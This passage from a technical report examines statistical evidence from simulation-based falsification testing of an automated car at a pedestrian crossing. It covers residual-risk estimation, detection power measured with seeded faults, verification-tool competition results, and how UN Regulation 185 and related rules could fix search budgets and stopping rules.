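They tested stopping on a pool of runs built to resemble a generative simulator's output. With WM-Cov's selection, the rule stopped after 66 runs, none of them artefacts. Selecting for coverage alone took 109 runs and included some artefacts, but reached higher coverage. As described for this experiment, the rule checked coverage growth, new failure types and artefacts, but not the width of the interval. Even 66 random runs without a failure would leave an upper limit of 4.4% on the failure probability. The selection also tends to pick the runs that add the most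 coverage first, which is part of why growth slows. The paper states that its evidence doesn't establish that a system is safe.

### A search that has stopped looking elsewhere

In the same experiment, selecting the riskiest runs also met the stopping rule early, after covering only a narrow area. An adaptive search can do the same. By the fourth round of the cross-entropy search, nearly all 500 tests are failures in region B. If these failures are all of one kind, no kind appears exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate for that round is zero. This estimate is nearly right for this search, because the next test will almost certainly show the same failure, but it gives no information about the rest of the cube.

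Pooling the rounds doesn't solve the problem. Suppose eight kinds each appeared once among the 500 uniform tests in the first round, giving an estimate of 8/500 = 0.016. If the next 1,500 tests repeat none of those eight and add no other kinds seen only once, the pooled estimate falls to 8/2,000 = 0.004, but a new uniform test would still have about a 1.6% chance of showing a new kind.

Fuzzers such as AFL adapt by keeping each input that reaches new code as a "seed" and modifying it to make further inputs, so they can become better at finding a particular error as the search goes on. Böhme expected the resulting bias to fade as new seeds became rare. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for non-adaptive testing substantially underestimate the risk in such searches. An engineer who relies on them might need a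 search orders of magnitude longer to bring the risk down to the estimated level.

They proposed two types of correction, which Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe. The Reset estimator looks for kinds seen once only among tests run since a recent seed was added. The Mean Local estimator makes a separate estimate for each seed and weights it by the probability that the fuzzer will use that seed next. Suppose a fuzzer chooses equally between an old seed, with two kinds seen once in 1,000 tests, and a new one, with one in 20. The weighted estimate is

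0.5 × 2/1,000 + 0.5 × 1/20 = 0.026

whereas pooling the tests gives 3/1,020, or 0.003. A seed that the fuzzer has never used counts as certain to show something new.

Mean Local performed best in the 2021 experiments, while Reset sometimes gave estimates that were too low. Neither would correct the estimate for the converged cross-entropy search. Using only recent tests would reduce the estimate to zero, and weighting by where the search will go next gives almost no weight to the areas it has abandoned.

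In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme points to adaptive cluster sampling, a group of methods for estimation when many species are very rare or live in only one place. Horvitz–Thompson weighting, a standard correction for uneven sampling, divides each observation by its probability of being sampled. The tester must know that probability, and it must not be zero. A search that almost never visits region A provides no observations there to reweight.

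The tester can avoid these difficulties by applying the Good–Turing formula only to the random half of a mixed search. The resulting estimate may be somewhat high, because it treats as unseen any kinds that only the adaptive half has found.

### What counts as a new kind

The estimate also depends on how the tester groups her runs. The table shows the same 4,000 random tests, all of which passed, grouped in three ways.

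| Grouping | Kinds seen exactly once | Estimated chance of a new kind |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 0 | 0 |
| What the car did | 12 | 0.003 |
| Cell in the full grid of 100,000 | about 3,840 | 0.96 |

Testing looks less complete the more finely failures are grouped, from finished under the coarsest grouping to hardly begun under the finest. A coarse grouping can also lead a tester to overlook a defect that the search has already found. If "came too close to the pedestrian" is a single kind of failure, a tester who has already seen one in region B will treat her first failure in region A as a repeat, even though the two need different repairs.

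In software, one test usually covers many pieces of code, and counting each piece separately can distort the estimate. Lee and Böhme give an example in which the 100th test enters a rarely used part of a program. The number of pieces seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, so the formula gives 10.21, which cannot be a probability. They instead count the tests that contain at least one such piece, of which there are three, and get an estimate of 0.03.

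Lee and Böhme compared the two counts on eight programs, with 20 non-adaptive runs of each. They took the true discovery probability to be the share of tests that found something new when they ran as many tests again. In one run on a font library, 425 pieces of code had appeared once after 24 hours, but they came from only 59 tests. When the run was extended by the same number of tests, 58 of the added tests reached new code. Across the programs, the median error from counting tests was a fifth of that from counting pieces of code. Counting tests was less accurate when discoveries were very rare. Six hours into a run on an image library, the predicted number of further tests reaching new code was nine, but only one did.

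A program can identify pieces of code, but someone has to decide when two driving failures are the same. In a check of 141 labels in the WM-Cov study, exact agreement was only 41%, mainly because of disagreements over what counted as a duplicate. Ecologists have this problem too. In a study that Böhme cites, experts were right only 60% of the time when they judged whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee. Merging two kinds of failure that may be distinct can be enough to satisfy a stopping rule, so the tester should set the rules for grouping failures before she sees any results.

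### Failures that give no warning

Böhme's main hypothesis is that the rare kinds a search has found contain almost all the available information about the kinds it hasn't found. Region B fits this hypothesis well. On the slope around it, scenarios in which the car stops with a robustness value between 0 and 0.5 m fill 0.00031 of the cube, 31 times the volume of region B. On average, about 1.2 of 4,000 random tests would land there, so a near miss may well be among the kinds seen once before any test fails.

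The car behaves normally right up to the edge of region A, so no rare kind appears before a test hits the region. After 500 random tests, 61% of searches have not hit it, so it contributes nothing to the estimate, although the next test has a 0.001 chance of hitting it. In 30% of searches, exactly one test has hit it, so it contributes 1/500 = 0.002, although it has already been discovered. These errors cancel over many searches, which is why the formula is right on average. But for a tester who has seen no failures, the region's contribution is always too low.

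Lee and Böhme avoid an estimate of zero by counting at least one kind of finding as seen once. After 2,000 random tests that miss region A, this minimum gives an estimate of 0.0005, which is half the region's volume. The zero-failure limit of 0.0015 is larger than the region's volume.

Sudden discoveries also occur in real programs. In Böhme's run on the image library, the number of paths found seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 shortly before the six-hour mark. It then rose sharply, reaching 5,392 by the end of the week. Such jumps can happen when a fuzzer finds a "magic number", a short code at the start of a file without which the program ignores the rest. Böhme compares a fuzzer that has not yet found the code to a survey of the world's rainforests that never visits Madagascar and so misses the species found only there.

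One objection to all such estimates is that anyone can write a program with a branch that random tests will almost never reach. Böhme replies in *Assurance in Software Testing* that the statistics require no assumptions about how many behaviours exist or how likely each one is, and that typical programs don't resemble this counterexample. A very rare branch adds very little to the chance that the next test shows something new, but a chance of 0.00001 per random test can still mean frequent failures in traffic if the conditions in region B are common on the road. Whether typical programs resemble the counterexample is an empirical question, and Böhme's evidence comes from software such as parsers and image libraries. A pedestrian detector that suddenly fails in a particular mixture of fog and low sun may resemble the counterexample more closely.

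## What a failed search allows one to claim

When a search ends without a counterexample, the pedestrian tester would like to conclude that the car is safe at this crossing. The passed tests don't imply this on their own. The conclusion also needs six premises:

1. The parameter space contains the conditions that matter on the road.
2. The simulator and its images reproduce these conditions, so a car that passes in simulation would also pass in reality.
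3. The test oracle recognises failures.
4. The search would probably have found a failure region of the size and shape she wants to rule out.
5. She didn't choose the stopping rule after seeing the results.
6. The version she tested is the version that will drive on the road.

If the tester gives each of the six premises a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all of them are true could be as low as 70%. A 95% confidence level calculated from her tests covers only the premise about finding a failure region.

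### No conclusion, or a limited one

Pedrielli and colleagues call it an important open question what anyone can conclude when a search uses its whole budget without finding a failure. The strictest answer is nothing, because the car could pass every scenario the tester ran and still fail somewhere between them. After an adaptive search, the gaps between tested scenarios may be large. Some methods are proven to reach the lowest robustness value eventually, but the proofs set no limit on how many tests that takes.

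This argument defeats the claim that the car never fails, but it is much weaker against the claim that the car fails in less than a stated fraction of the space. A car that fails in 0.1% of the space has only a 5% chance of passing 2,995 random tests, so if a car passes them all, either it fails less often than that or the tester was unusually lucky.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo bases her account of evidence on this kind of reasoning. She holds that a claim passes a severe test if the result fits the claim and the test would very probably have given a worse-fitting result if the claim were false. By this standard, 2,995 random passes severely test the claim that the failure volume is below 0.001. The same passes hardly test the claim that region B is absent, because a car with region B would pass them all 97% of the time.

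This graded view requires the tester to know how likely her search was to find a failure if one existed. If she doesn't know, she cannot rebut the strict view.

### Detection power

That probability is the search's detection power. Suppose the tester gives a failure region a prior probability π of existing, and her search has power P for it. After a failed search, the probability that the region exists is

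π(1 − P) / (π(1 − P) + 1 − π)

If the prior probability that region A contains a failure is 50%, a failed search with a power of 0.95 (a 95% chance of finding a failure if one exists) lowers that probability to 0.05/1.05, or 4.8%. A failed search with a power of 0.4 lowers it only to 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%.

The table applies the formula to both regions, with an even prior for each. The mixed search in the last row has 2,995 random tests and 2,995 adaptive tests.

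| Search without a failure | Power for A | Probability that A exists | Power for B | Probability that B exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 random tests | 39% | 38% | 0.5% | 49.9% |
| 2,995 random tests | 95% | 4.8% | 3% | 49% |
| 5,990 mixed tests | 95% | 4.8% | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |

The prior matters as much as the power. If the tester initially gives region A a 90% chance of existing, a failed search with a power of 0.95 lowers that to 31%. If she starts at 10%, the same search lowers it to 0.6%. Power doesn't depend on anyone's prior, so she can report it and let readers apply their own priors.

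For an adaptive search, the power to detect one failure region also depends on the rest of the space. Suppose engineers have partly repaired region B, raising its lowest robustness value from −0.5 m to 0.3 m. Robustness still falls toward that minimum, so a cross-entropy search concentrates its later tests around it. After 2,000 tests without a failure, the search's power for region A is only 39%, all of it from the first round, which samples uniformly. The power of 2,000 random tests would be 86%.

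### What one tool misses and another finds

The falsification category of ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition between verification tools, shows how widely detection power can vary. Research groups test their tools on the same simulated control systems, including an automatic transmission, an engine's fuel controller and a line of cars following each other. Each tool gets ten trials per requirement. The systems contain no cameras, so the results concern the search rather than perception.

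The limit was 300 simulations per trial in 2021 and was later raised to 1,500 to compare the tools more accurately on difficult problems (Menghi, Arcaini and colleagues, 2023, *ARCH-COMP 2023 Category Report*). The table gives results for inputs in a fixed format (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*). Each cell gives the number of trials out of ten that found a violation, then the average number of simulations in those trials. ARIsTEO searches on a surrogate model, CRLFal uses reinforcement learning, and ForeSee searches the parts of a requirement separately.

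| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | CRLFal | ForeSee | Part-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission: speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (31) |
| Transmission: low engine speed keeps the car below 50 for 8 s | 10 (472) | 4 (982) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) | 10 (308) |
| Following cars: the last gap keeps returning to at least 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 (44) | 8 (523) | 0 |
| Fuel controller: small error in power mode | 0 | 0 | no result | 10 (1) | 0 |

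The speed limit of 120 shows that a requirement can be easy to violate even when its failure volume is small. If all ten random trials used their full budget, they ran 15,000 simulations without a violation, which limits the failure volume to 0.0002 at 95% confidence. CRLFal needed only 31 simulations on average to find one. GLLMPro, a tool that uses the language model GPT-5 to generate inputs, violated the requirement with its first simulation in every trial. The prompt included the input names, throttle and brake, and full throttle without braking is the obvious way to exceed a speed limit. Random inputs almost never hold the throttle high and the brake low for the whole run, but a driver can easily do so.

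ForeSee also found a violation of the fuel controller's requirement in its first simulation each time. The search had no robustness values to learn from before then, so this success must come from where it started. Starting the same way may give no advantage on another system.

Power also depends on the simulation budget. Random search took 472 simulations on average to violate the requirement in the second row. At that rate, a budget of 300 gives a power of about 47%, and 1,500 gives 96%. But ten trials give only a rough estimate of power. At 95% confidence, zero successes in ten are compatible with a power of up to 26%, and ten successes with a power as low as 74%.

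A tool's name and budget don't determine its power to find violations. ATheNA, which combines robustness values with hints from its users, found violations of the speed limit in all ten fixed-format trials in 2023 and in none in 2026. The reports give the same budget and optimiser, simulated annealing, for both years. A version of Bayesian optimisation also succeeded ten times in 2023. A later version succeeded five times in 2026, but its 1,500 simulations were split among all the transmission's requirements.

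Part-X was the only tool that also estimated the failure volume. On the car-following problem, it gave a 95% interval from zero to zero, although CRLFal and ForeSee had found violations that the organisers confirmed. The failure region could have been too small for Part-X to detect. That doesn't explain the result for a requirement that the transmission stay in second gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it, where Part-X again gave an upper limit of zero despite finding violations in all ten trials. Random search needed only 74 simulations on average to find a violation, which suggests a failure volume above 1%. Khandait and colleagues refrain from analysing these intervals in depth, but the intervals are a strong reason to check a model's estimate of the failure volume separately before accepting it.

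A competition with real driving tasks found similar differences. Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues (2023), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2023*, gave six tools three hours each to generate roads on which a simulated car would leave its lane. When the car was steered by DAVE-2, a neural network that uses camera images, the winning tool, CRAG, found an average of six failures per run. Another tool, Spirale, found one failure in total over five runs, so four of its runs found none, even though CRAG repeatedly made the same car fail. Generating more roads didn't guarantee more failures. WOGAN generated about four times as many roads as CRAG, nearly half of them invalid, and averaged 0.4 failures per run.

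### Measuring power with seeded faults

These competitions can compare tools only on failures that someone has found. A tester can measure a search's power directly by planting ("seeding") faults, as Proma and Alexander did, and counting how often the search finds them. For the pedestrian car, she could add a small program that deletes the detector's output whenever the sun, fog and clothing parameters lie inside a chosen box. She then runs the complete search with its normal budget, records whether it finds the fault, moves the box to a new random position and repeats.

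The share of searches that succeed estimates the power for faults of that kind. If 19 of 20 succeed, one can claim a power of at least 78% at 95% confidence. Claiming a power of at least 95% at the same confidence requires 59 searches, all successful. With a budget of 2,995 simulations per search and one minute per simulation, those searches could take up to 123 days.

The tester can measure her search's power against faults with sudden edges, like region A, without running more simulations. She places 10,000 boxes at random positions in the parameter space and counts how many contain at least one test from the log of her finished search. This works even if the search was adaptive, because such a fault changes nothing outside its box, so a search on a repeatable simulator would choose the same tests until one landed inside. A fault with a slope around it would have changed the robustness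 values that guided the search, so she has to run the search again to measure its power against that kind.

The result of testing a search with planted faults depends on which faults the tester chooses, and the easiest to plant are often the easiest to find. Delaying the brakes by 0.3 seconds takes one line of code and makes the car slightly worse in most scenarios, so the search can follow a gradual decline in performance towards a failure. It is much harder to make a neural network miss people only in one combination of fog, light and clothing. Earlier tests will also have removed many of the obvious faults, so those that remain are likely to be harder to find than a typical planted one.

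Suppose a search finds nearly every fault with a slope but only 39% of those with a sudden edge. If nine-tenths of the planted faults have slopes, the measured power is about 94%. But if any fault left in the car has a sudden edge, the true power is 39%. With an even prior, the tester would report a 6% chance that a fault remains after a failed search, when the correct figure is 38%.

ARCH-COMP's problems may similarly make the tools look more effective than they would be on a real car, whose faults aren't chosen to be findable. Menghi and colleagues explain that the fuel controller's limits were "chosen to make falsification possible but reasonably hard".

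A tester can reduce the bias by reporting power separately for each kind and size of fault, and by including faults that engineers found late in earlier versions. A separate team should plant the faults so that the tester can't tune the search to their positions. Counting the failures a search finds is a poor substitute for measuring its power, because many of them may be duplicates. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* cites a check that found only four distinct accidents among 52 produced by a tool called DoppelTest.

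### What the parameters leave out

A search with high power inside the parameter space gives no information about conditions outside it. Even the rules for generating inputs can affect whether a search finds a violation. ARCH-COMP includes a requirement that the transmission stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. With the fixed format, in which throttle and brake jump between constant values, random search found a violation in all ten trials and needed about 20 simulations. When participants could choose how the inputs varied over time, random search found a violation in one of ten trials. The budget was 1,500 simulations in both cases.

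A simulated pedestrian who never hesitates could hide a failure in the same way. Accident reports and recordings of real crossings can support the tester's choice of parameters, especially if she checks these sources after she has settled on the space. If a new set of recordings contains many events that no concrete scenario in the space could reproduce, the space is too narrow. Recordings without such events make common omissions less likely, but they can't rule out rare ones.

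Some testers shrink the space by running only the hardest scenarios, assuming that a car that passes those will pass easier ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* calls this property rationality. It also describes determinacy, which means that if a car completes a manoeuvre from one state, it would also complete it from every state along the way. Most of the eight open autopilots tested for the paper didn't satisfy these properties. A pass in dense fog therefore isn't evidence that a car would pass in light fog, unless the tester has checked that this car behaves consistently.

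### Passes that are not evidence of safety

An oracle can miss a failure because its threshold is too loose. In the driving competition, a run with one of the two cars counted as a failure only if more than 85% of the car was outside the lane. That threshold may suit a contest to find severe failures, but a safety claim based on passing runs would need to state it.

A correct verdict can also be uninformative. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* describes two cars approaching a merge at the same constant speed. They can collide only if both are within 5 m of the merge point at the same time. If their starting distances from it differ by more than 10 m, they miss each other even if the tested car ignores the other. The paper calls such scenarios irrelevant and counts a pass in them as a false acceptance.

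A tester can identify these scenarios by rerunning them with a car that doesn't react. If that car also passes, passing the scenario is not evidence that a car can react. In the pedestrian cube, a car that doesn't brake always comes too close, so every pass depends on braking.

A tester can check the oracle by seeing whether it flags every failure in a set of recordings of known failures, and by having people review a random sample of runs that passed. ARCH-COMP uses a separate program to check the violations that participants submit, which exposes false alarms. In 2023 the tool FalCAuN reported violations of one transmission requirement in all ten trials, but the checker confirmed none of them, probably because FalCAuN had evaluated the signals only at discrete points in time. Checking reported violations can't reveal failures that a tool wrongly recorded as passes, which are the errors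 that matter after an unsuccessful search.

### From simulated passes to the track

Fremont and colleagues used 23 track runs to check whether a car that passes in simulation also passes in reality. The car failed one of the 15 runs of test cases it had passed in simulation, and five of the eight runs of cases it had failed in simulation. If all the runs were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the simulation did predict what happened on the track. The team concludes that testers can systematically evaluate and bridge the gap between simulation and reality.

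Fifteen runs are too few to support a strong claim about passes. With one failure among them, the probability that a simulated pass fails on the track could be as high as 28% at 95% confidence. Even this figure assumes that the runs are independent and that the passing scenarios were chosen at random, and repeated runs of the same scenario aren't independent.

For a car with rare failures, this premise can be harder to support than the one about detection power. Suppose 2,995 random simulations pass, so the simulated failure volume is below 0.001 at 95% confidence. If one in 100 simulated passes would fail in reality, the real car fails in about 1% of the space, ten times that limit. The tester would need 2,995 track runs without a failure to show, from track runs alone, that fewer than one in 1,000 simulated passes would fail in reality. The same number of track runs on random scenarios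 would establish the 0.001 limit for the real car without the simulator.

Comparing measured distances instead of verdicts gives more information per run because it shows how large the simulator's error was. But even if 59 comparisons all agree within 0.4 m, the error could still be larger in up to 5% of scenarios, at 95% confidence. To claim more, the tester needs reasons to think that the error is small in scenarios nobody has compared. Providing those reasons is the task of simulator qualification.

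A track team can control when a pedestrian sets off and pauses, but it can't produce a low sun and a particular density of fog on demand. The conditions that define region A are therefore among the hardest to reproduce outside the simulator.

### Discarded failures and changed versions

A tester can make a search look unsuccessful by deciding afterwards which failures count. She may have good reasons to discard some. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* cites a manual analysis of 192 accidents generated by the tool AV-Fuzzer, in which 151 were attributed to other vehicles. But if she judges each collision only after it happens, she can find a reason to excuse almost any of them. If she dismisses a single genuine failure in 2,995 tests as a simulator error, she will report a failure-volume limit of 0.001 when it should be about 0.0016.

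Choosing which search to report is worse. Suppose she runs a search of 500 random tests three times and reports only a run that found no failure. A car with region A passes any one run 61% of the time, but it has a 94% chance of passing at least one of the three. The chance of detecting the region therefore falls from 39% to 6%, although the reported run is an ordinary search of 500 random tests.

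A dated plan, written before the first simulation, can guard against both problems if it fixes the budget, the stopping rule and the grounds for discarding a run. The log must also include every search, with its random seed, so that an outsider can check that none is missing.

The log should also identify the exact software and settings, because engineers might change a detection threshold after the search. The test computer might also process images faster than the one in the car. A digital fingerprint of the software can show that the code is the same, but not that it runs equally fast. Rerunning a sample of the tests on the car's computer can reveal a timing difference.

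### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

Which premises the tester needs depends on how much she wants to claim. The table starts with claims about the simulated car.

| Claim after a search without failures | In the pedestrian example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| No failure at the tested points | These 500 scenarios passed | A correct oracle |
| None within a stated distance | None within 0.03 of a test with a 0.3 m margin | A correct oracle and a reliable limit on how fast the robustness value changes, here 10 m per unit |
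| Failure volume below a bound | Below 0.001 at 95% confidence after 2,995 passes | A correct oracle, independent random tests, and rules for stopping and counting failures that she fixed in advance |
| Probably none, under a model | A 95% probability that no scenario fails | A correct oracle and a model that fits the car, including any sudden jumps |
| None at all | No scenario in the cube fails | A correct oracle and either a proof or a reliable limit on change, with tests close enough together |

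The order is only approximate. A claim about distance rules out every failure in the part of the cube it covers, though that part may be less than 1% of the cube. A claim about volume applies to the whole cube but does not guarantee that any particular scenario passes. If the boxes around the tests fill the cube, the claim about distance rules out all failures.

Even the weakest claim needs care when repeated runs of the same scenario give different results. A scenario that fails half the time has an even chance of passing a single run. Unless the tester repeats the runs, she can claim only that these particular runs passed.

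Two of the claims in the table depend on detection power. For the claim about volume, random sampling is known to have at least a 95% chance of finding a failure when failures fill 0.001 of the cube, whatever their shape. For the claim based on a model, the power depends on the model's assumptions about which failures are possible. A prior for region A combined with a measured detection power is a small model. It can support the claim that region A probably doesn't exist, but not the claim that no failure exists, because it leaves out every other kind of failure.

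To apply any of the five claims to real crossings, the tester must also show that the simulator is accurate enough and that the tested version is the one on the road. For a claim about the crossing as a whole, she must also show that the parameters include the conditions that matter there. If she has only 500 passes from an adaptive search of unknown power, and no reliable limit on how fast the robustness value changes, she can claim only that the simulated car passed those 500 tests.

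## Writing a search budget into a requirement

So far the tester has set her own ranges, budget and stopping rule. If an authority has to approve the car, an outsider must be able to check those choices, so they should be written into a requirement before the search starts. New international rules require manufacturers to explain how they chose their scenarios, but let them set most of the numbers.

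### What the international rules require

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle standards adopted UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26). Both apply to systems that do all of the driving within stated conditions, including systems that expect a person to take over when asked. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan and the members of the EU, and that these countries recognise each other's approvals. A global technical regulation is a template, and countries such as the United States, China and Canada each decide whether to adopt it.

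R185 is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict test methods and pass marks. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules, reproduces a session report in which Japan's representative explained this approach. A safety case is a structured argument that backs claims about the car with evidence, and here it must show that the car is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

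*UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a post by Foretellix, which sells coverage software, quotes the regulation's passages on choosing scenarios. Manufacturers must describe how they find, generate and select scenarios, and must use suitable techniques to explore the parameter space. The selection must include normal driving, critical situations and system faults. The safety case must also state the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage", where ODD (operational design domain) means the conditions in which the system is meant to drive. Assessors then judge whether the combined results from simulation, track and road support the manufacturer's claims.

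These passages require a manufacturer to name a measure and a target, which is more than a demand for "enough" testing, but they let the manufacturer choose both. A manufacturer that picked pairwise coverage with a target of 99% could meet it with the 500 random tests discussed earlier, even though those tests covered very little of the full grid. An assessor could reject this as unreasonable, but the quoted passages contain no threshold to cite. In a September 2026 paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the UK listed requirements in R185 with no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement.

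### Guidance on the number of tests

An unfinished guidance document will explain how to apply the rules. One disputed passage explains paragraph 7.3.2.14 of R185, which covers how manufacturers select scenarios, including those in which the system must start a fallback response such as a safe stop. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed a new version of the passage. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the new version relates the word "sufficient" to the scope of the tests on the fallback response and encourages manufacturers to justify their number of scenarios. It no longer mentions user numbers or statistical methods for assessing sample size.

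The deleted statistics appeared alongside user numbers, so they may have concerned trials with human users more than simulations. The deletion is therefore weak evidence that the drafters rejected statistical limits for simulated tests. Still, the Commission's wording would require a manufacturer to justify its number of scenarios without defining a good justification.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes another proposal, from the engineering association SAE, that would let an assessor point out scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request tests of them. The assessor could also call for changes to initial conditions, parameter ranges or assumptions about the environment, up to and beyond the edge of the operational design domain. The manufacturer and the assessor would first have to agree on the test protocol.

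Neither wording is final. Working groups settled nearly 60 changes to the guidance in July 2026. The UN forum is scheduled to consider the revised document in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The guidance is also meant to explain the rules without adding obligations, so it could not impose a sample size. However, authorities may require demonstrations, audits or additional testing, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft GTR.

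### European tests and ISO standards

The EU's own regulation for fully automated vehicles, published by the European Commission in 2022 (2022/1426), includes a recital that calls for manufacturers and authorities to have common scenario parameters, and for criteria to judge virtual test results. The Commission's research centre, the JRC (2025), has added guidance on the tests that the approval authority carries out.

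The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment from March, adds a list of tests for cars that park themselves. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can order additional scenarios. One test puts an object in the car's path in eight kinds of place, such as behind a curve or on a ramp. On a downward ramp, the object goes between 0 and 1 m past the point where the slope becomes constant, which in this report's terms is a logical scenario with one parameter. The test doesn't specify how many positions to try within that metre, so a single run would satisfy its wording, although the authority may ask for more conditions.

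A bigger weakness is that the manufacturer specifies the size of the test object. The regulation defines the "smallest relevant object" as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, so a car that can't detect small children could be tested with a larger dummy unless the authority steps in. A separate clause requires the car to avoid all collisions with road users in its path, but the test still uses the object the manufacturer specified.

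An amendment to the GTR, submitted in June 2026, requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, GlobalAutoRegs reports. ISO/PAS 34506:2026 offers a method for judging the simulator itself. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* lists its three levels: how well the simulation performs, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. The ISO document can support an application under R185 but doesn't replace that regulation's requirements. ISO 34502 gives guidance on scenario-based safety evaluation. The scope in BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems* restricts it to limited-access highways, so it doesn't cover the pedestrian crossing.

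### Why "test sufficiently" and "run for 48 hours" fail

An assessor cannot check compliance with "The manufacturer shall test the car sufficiently." "The manufacturer shall run the search for 48 hours" seems better because the assessor can check the duration. The table shows what could be concluded from 48 hours without a failure in four set-ups.

| Set-up | Simulations in 48 hours | 95% limit on the failure volume |
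|---|---|---|
| Random tests, one minute each | 2,880 | 0.001 |
| Random tests, five minutes each | 576 | 0.005 |
| Random tests, one minute each, on 20 computers | 57,600 | 0.00005 |
| Cross-entropy search, one minute each | 2,880 | 0.006, from the 500 uniform tests in the first round |

The limits differ by a factor of more than 100, and a manufacturer could weaken the test by using a slower computer. A fixed number of simulations isn't enough either, as the last row shows.

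### The requirement, field by field

A checkable requirement names everything that could change the result. The table fills in the fields for the pedestrian car.

| Field | Entry for the pedestrian car | How an assessor can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Failure volume below 0.001, at 95% confidence | Recalculate it from the number of random tests |
| Parameters and ranges | Five parameters, each with its lowest and highest value in physical units | Compare them with the operational design domain and with recordings of real crossings |
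| Measure | Uniform over each range, with the parameters independent | Regenerate the scenarios from the random seed |
| System version | Fingerprint of the software and its settings, and the type of computer | Recalculate the fingerprint and rerun some tests on the car's own computer |
| Simulator | Version, 100 samples a second, known limitations | Read the qualification report and compare some runs with track tests |
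| Oracle | Failure if the gap between the car's body and the pedestrian falls below 0.5 m | Run it on recordings of known failures |
| Algorithm and settings | Cross-entropy search, four rounds of 500 tests, ten kept per round | Repeat the search from its log |
| Budget | 2,000 adaptive and 2,995 random simulations | Count the entries in the log |
| Stopping rule | Stop at the first failure, otherwise at the end of the budget | Compare the log with the rule |
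| Failures, invalid runs and retests | The first result counts, and new software means a new attempt | Look for repeated scenarios and missing numbers |
| Records | Parameters, robustness value, verdict, software version and time of every run | Replay the runs |

The requirement needs a separate entry for the sampling measure because tests drawn uniformly from the parameter space bound only the volume of the region where the car fails. To support a claim about how often the car fails in traffic, the manufacturer also has to record the source of its distribution of road scenarios.

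Invalid runs, such as those in which the simulator crashes, need a strict rule. On average, only about three of 2,995 random tests fall in region A, so if contact with the pedestrian crashes the simulator, discarding those three runs hides the entire defect. A safe rule is to repeat a crashed run once with identical settings and count it as a failure if it crashes again.

A rerun should never replace the result of a completed run. Suppose the manufacturer may repeat every failed test and counts a failure only if the repeat also fails. A scenario that fails half the time would then count as a failure only a quarter of the time, so the claim would understate its contribution by half. Results that vary between runs may become more common. In October 2026, Japan listed reproducibility among its concerns about end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does the whole driving task.

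GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) describes a gentler procedure for R185. If the assessor's tests show an apparent failure, the manufacturer repeats them. If the repeat tests also show the failure, the manufacturer has to develop a remedy. If the results differ, the manufacturer and assessor discuss the discrepancy and agree on what to do next. This makes sense for diagnosing a fault, but for a statistical claim, the first result has to stay in the count whatever the discussion concludes.

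Spot checks of the records are unlikely to catch a single falsified entry, which is all a manufacturer needs to turn a failed test into a pass. If an assessor replays 59 of the 2,995 random tests, chosen at random, the chance of catching that entry is 2%. Even if all 59 match the log, the assessor can conclude only that fewer than 5% of the entries are wrong, at 95% confidence. The assessor should therefore replay all 2,995 tests, which takes two days on one computer or five hours on ten.

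### A budget in two parts

Like the mixed search described earlier, the requirement can split the budget between an adaptive search, which suits defects like region B, and random tests, which suit defects like region A. The steps would run in this order:

1. A separate team makes 29 copies of the driving software and plants one fault in each. The adaptive search runs on every copy, with at most 2,000 simulations each, and must find all 29 faults.
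2. The manufacturer freezes the software and gives the assessor its fingerprint.
3. The same search, with the same settings and another 2,000 simulations, finds no failure in the frozen software.
4. The assessor draws a random seed, which generates 2,995 new scenarios, and the car passes all of them.

The number 29 comes from the same reasoning as the zero-failure bound. A search that finds only 90% of such faults would find 29 in a row with probability 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. With 28 faults the probability would be 5.2%, which is over the 5% limit. Finding all 29 therefore supports a detection power of at least 0.9 at 95% confidence.

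This holds for faults like the planted ones, so the requirement has to describe them. Here, each fault would increasingly delay the detector as the scenario approaches a randomly chosen point, with a failure region 0.1 wide in all five parameters. The faults planted at this stage should not have sudden edges, because a cross-entropy search finds a defect like region A 39% of the time and would almost never find 29 of them in a row. The random tests are meant to find those faults.

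The copies still contain the car's real defects, so when a search finds a failure, the team switches the planted fault off and repeats the run. If the car still fails, the failure is a real counterexample, and the manufacturer has to repair the defect. This is likely to happen with region A, because the 29 searches begin with up to 14,500 uniform tests in total.

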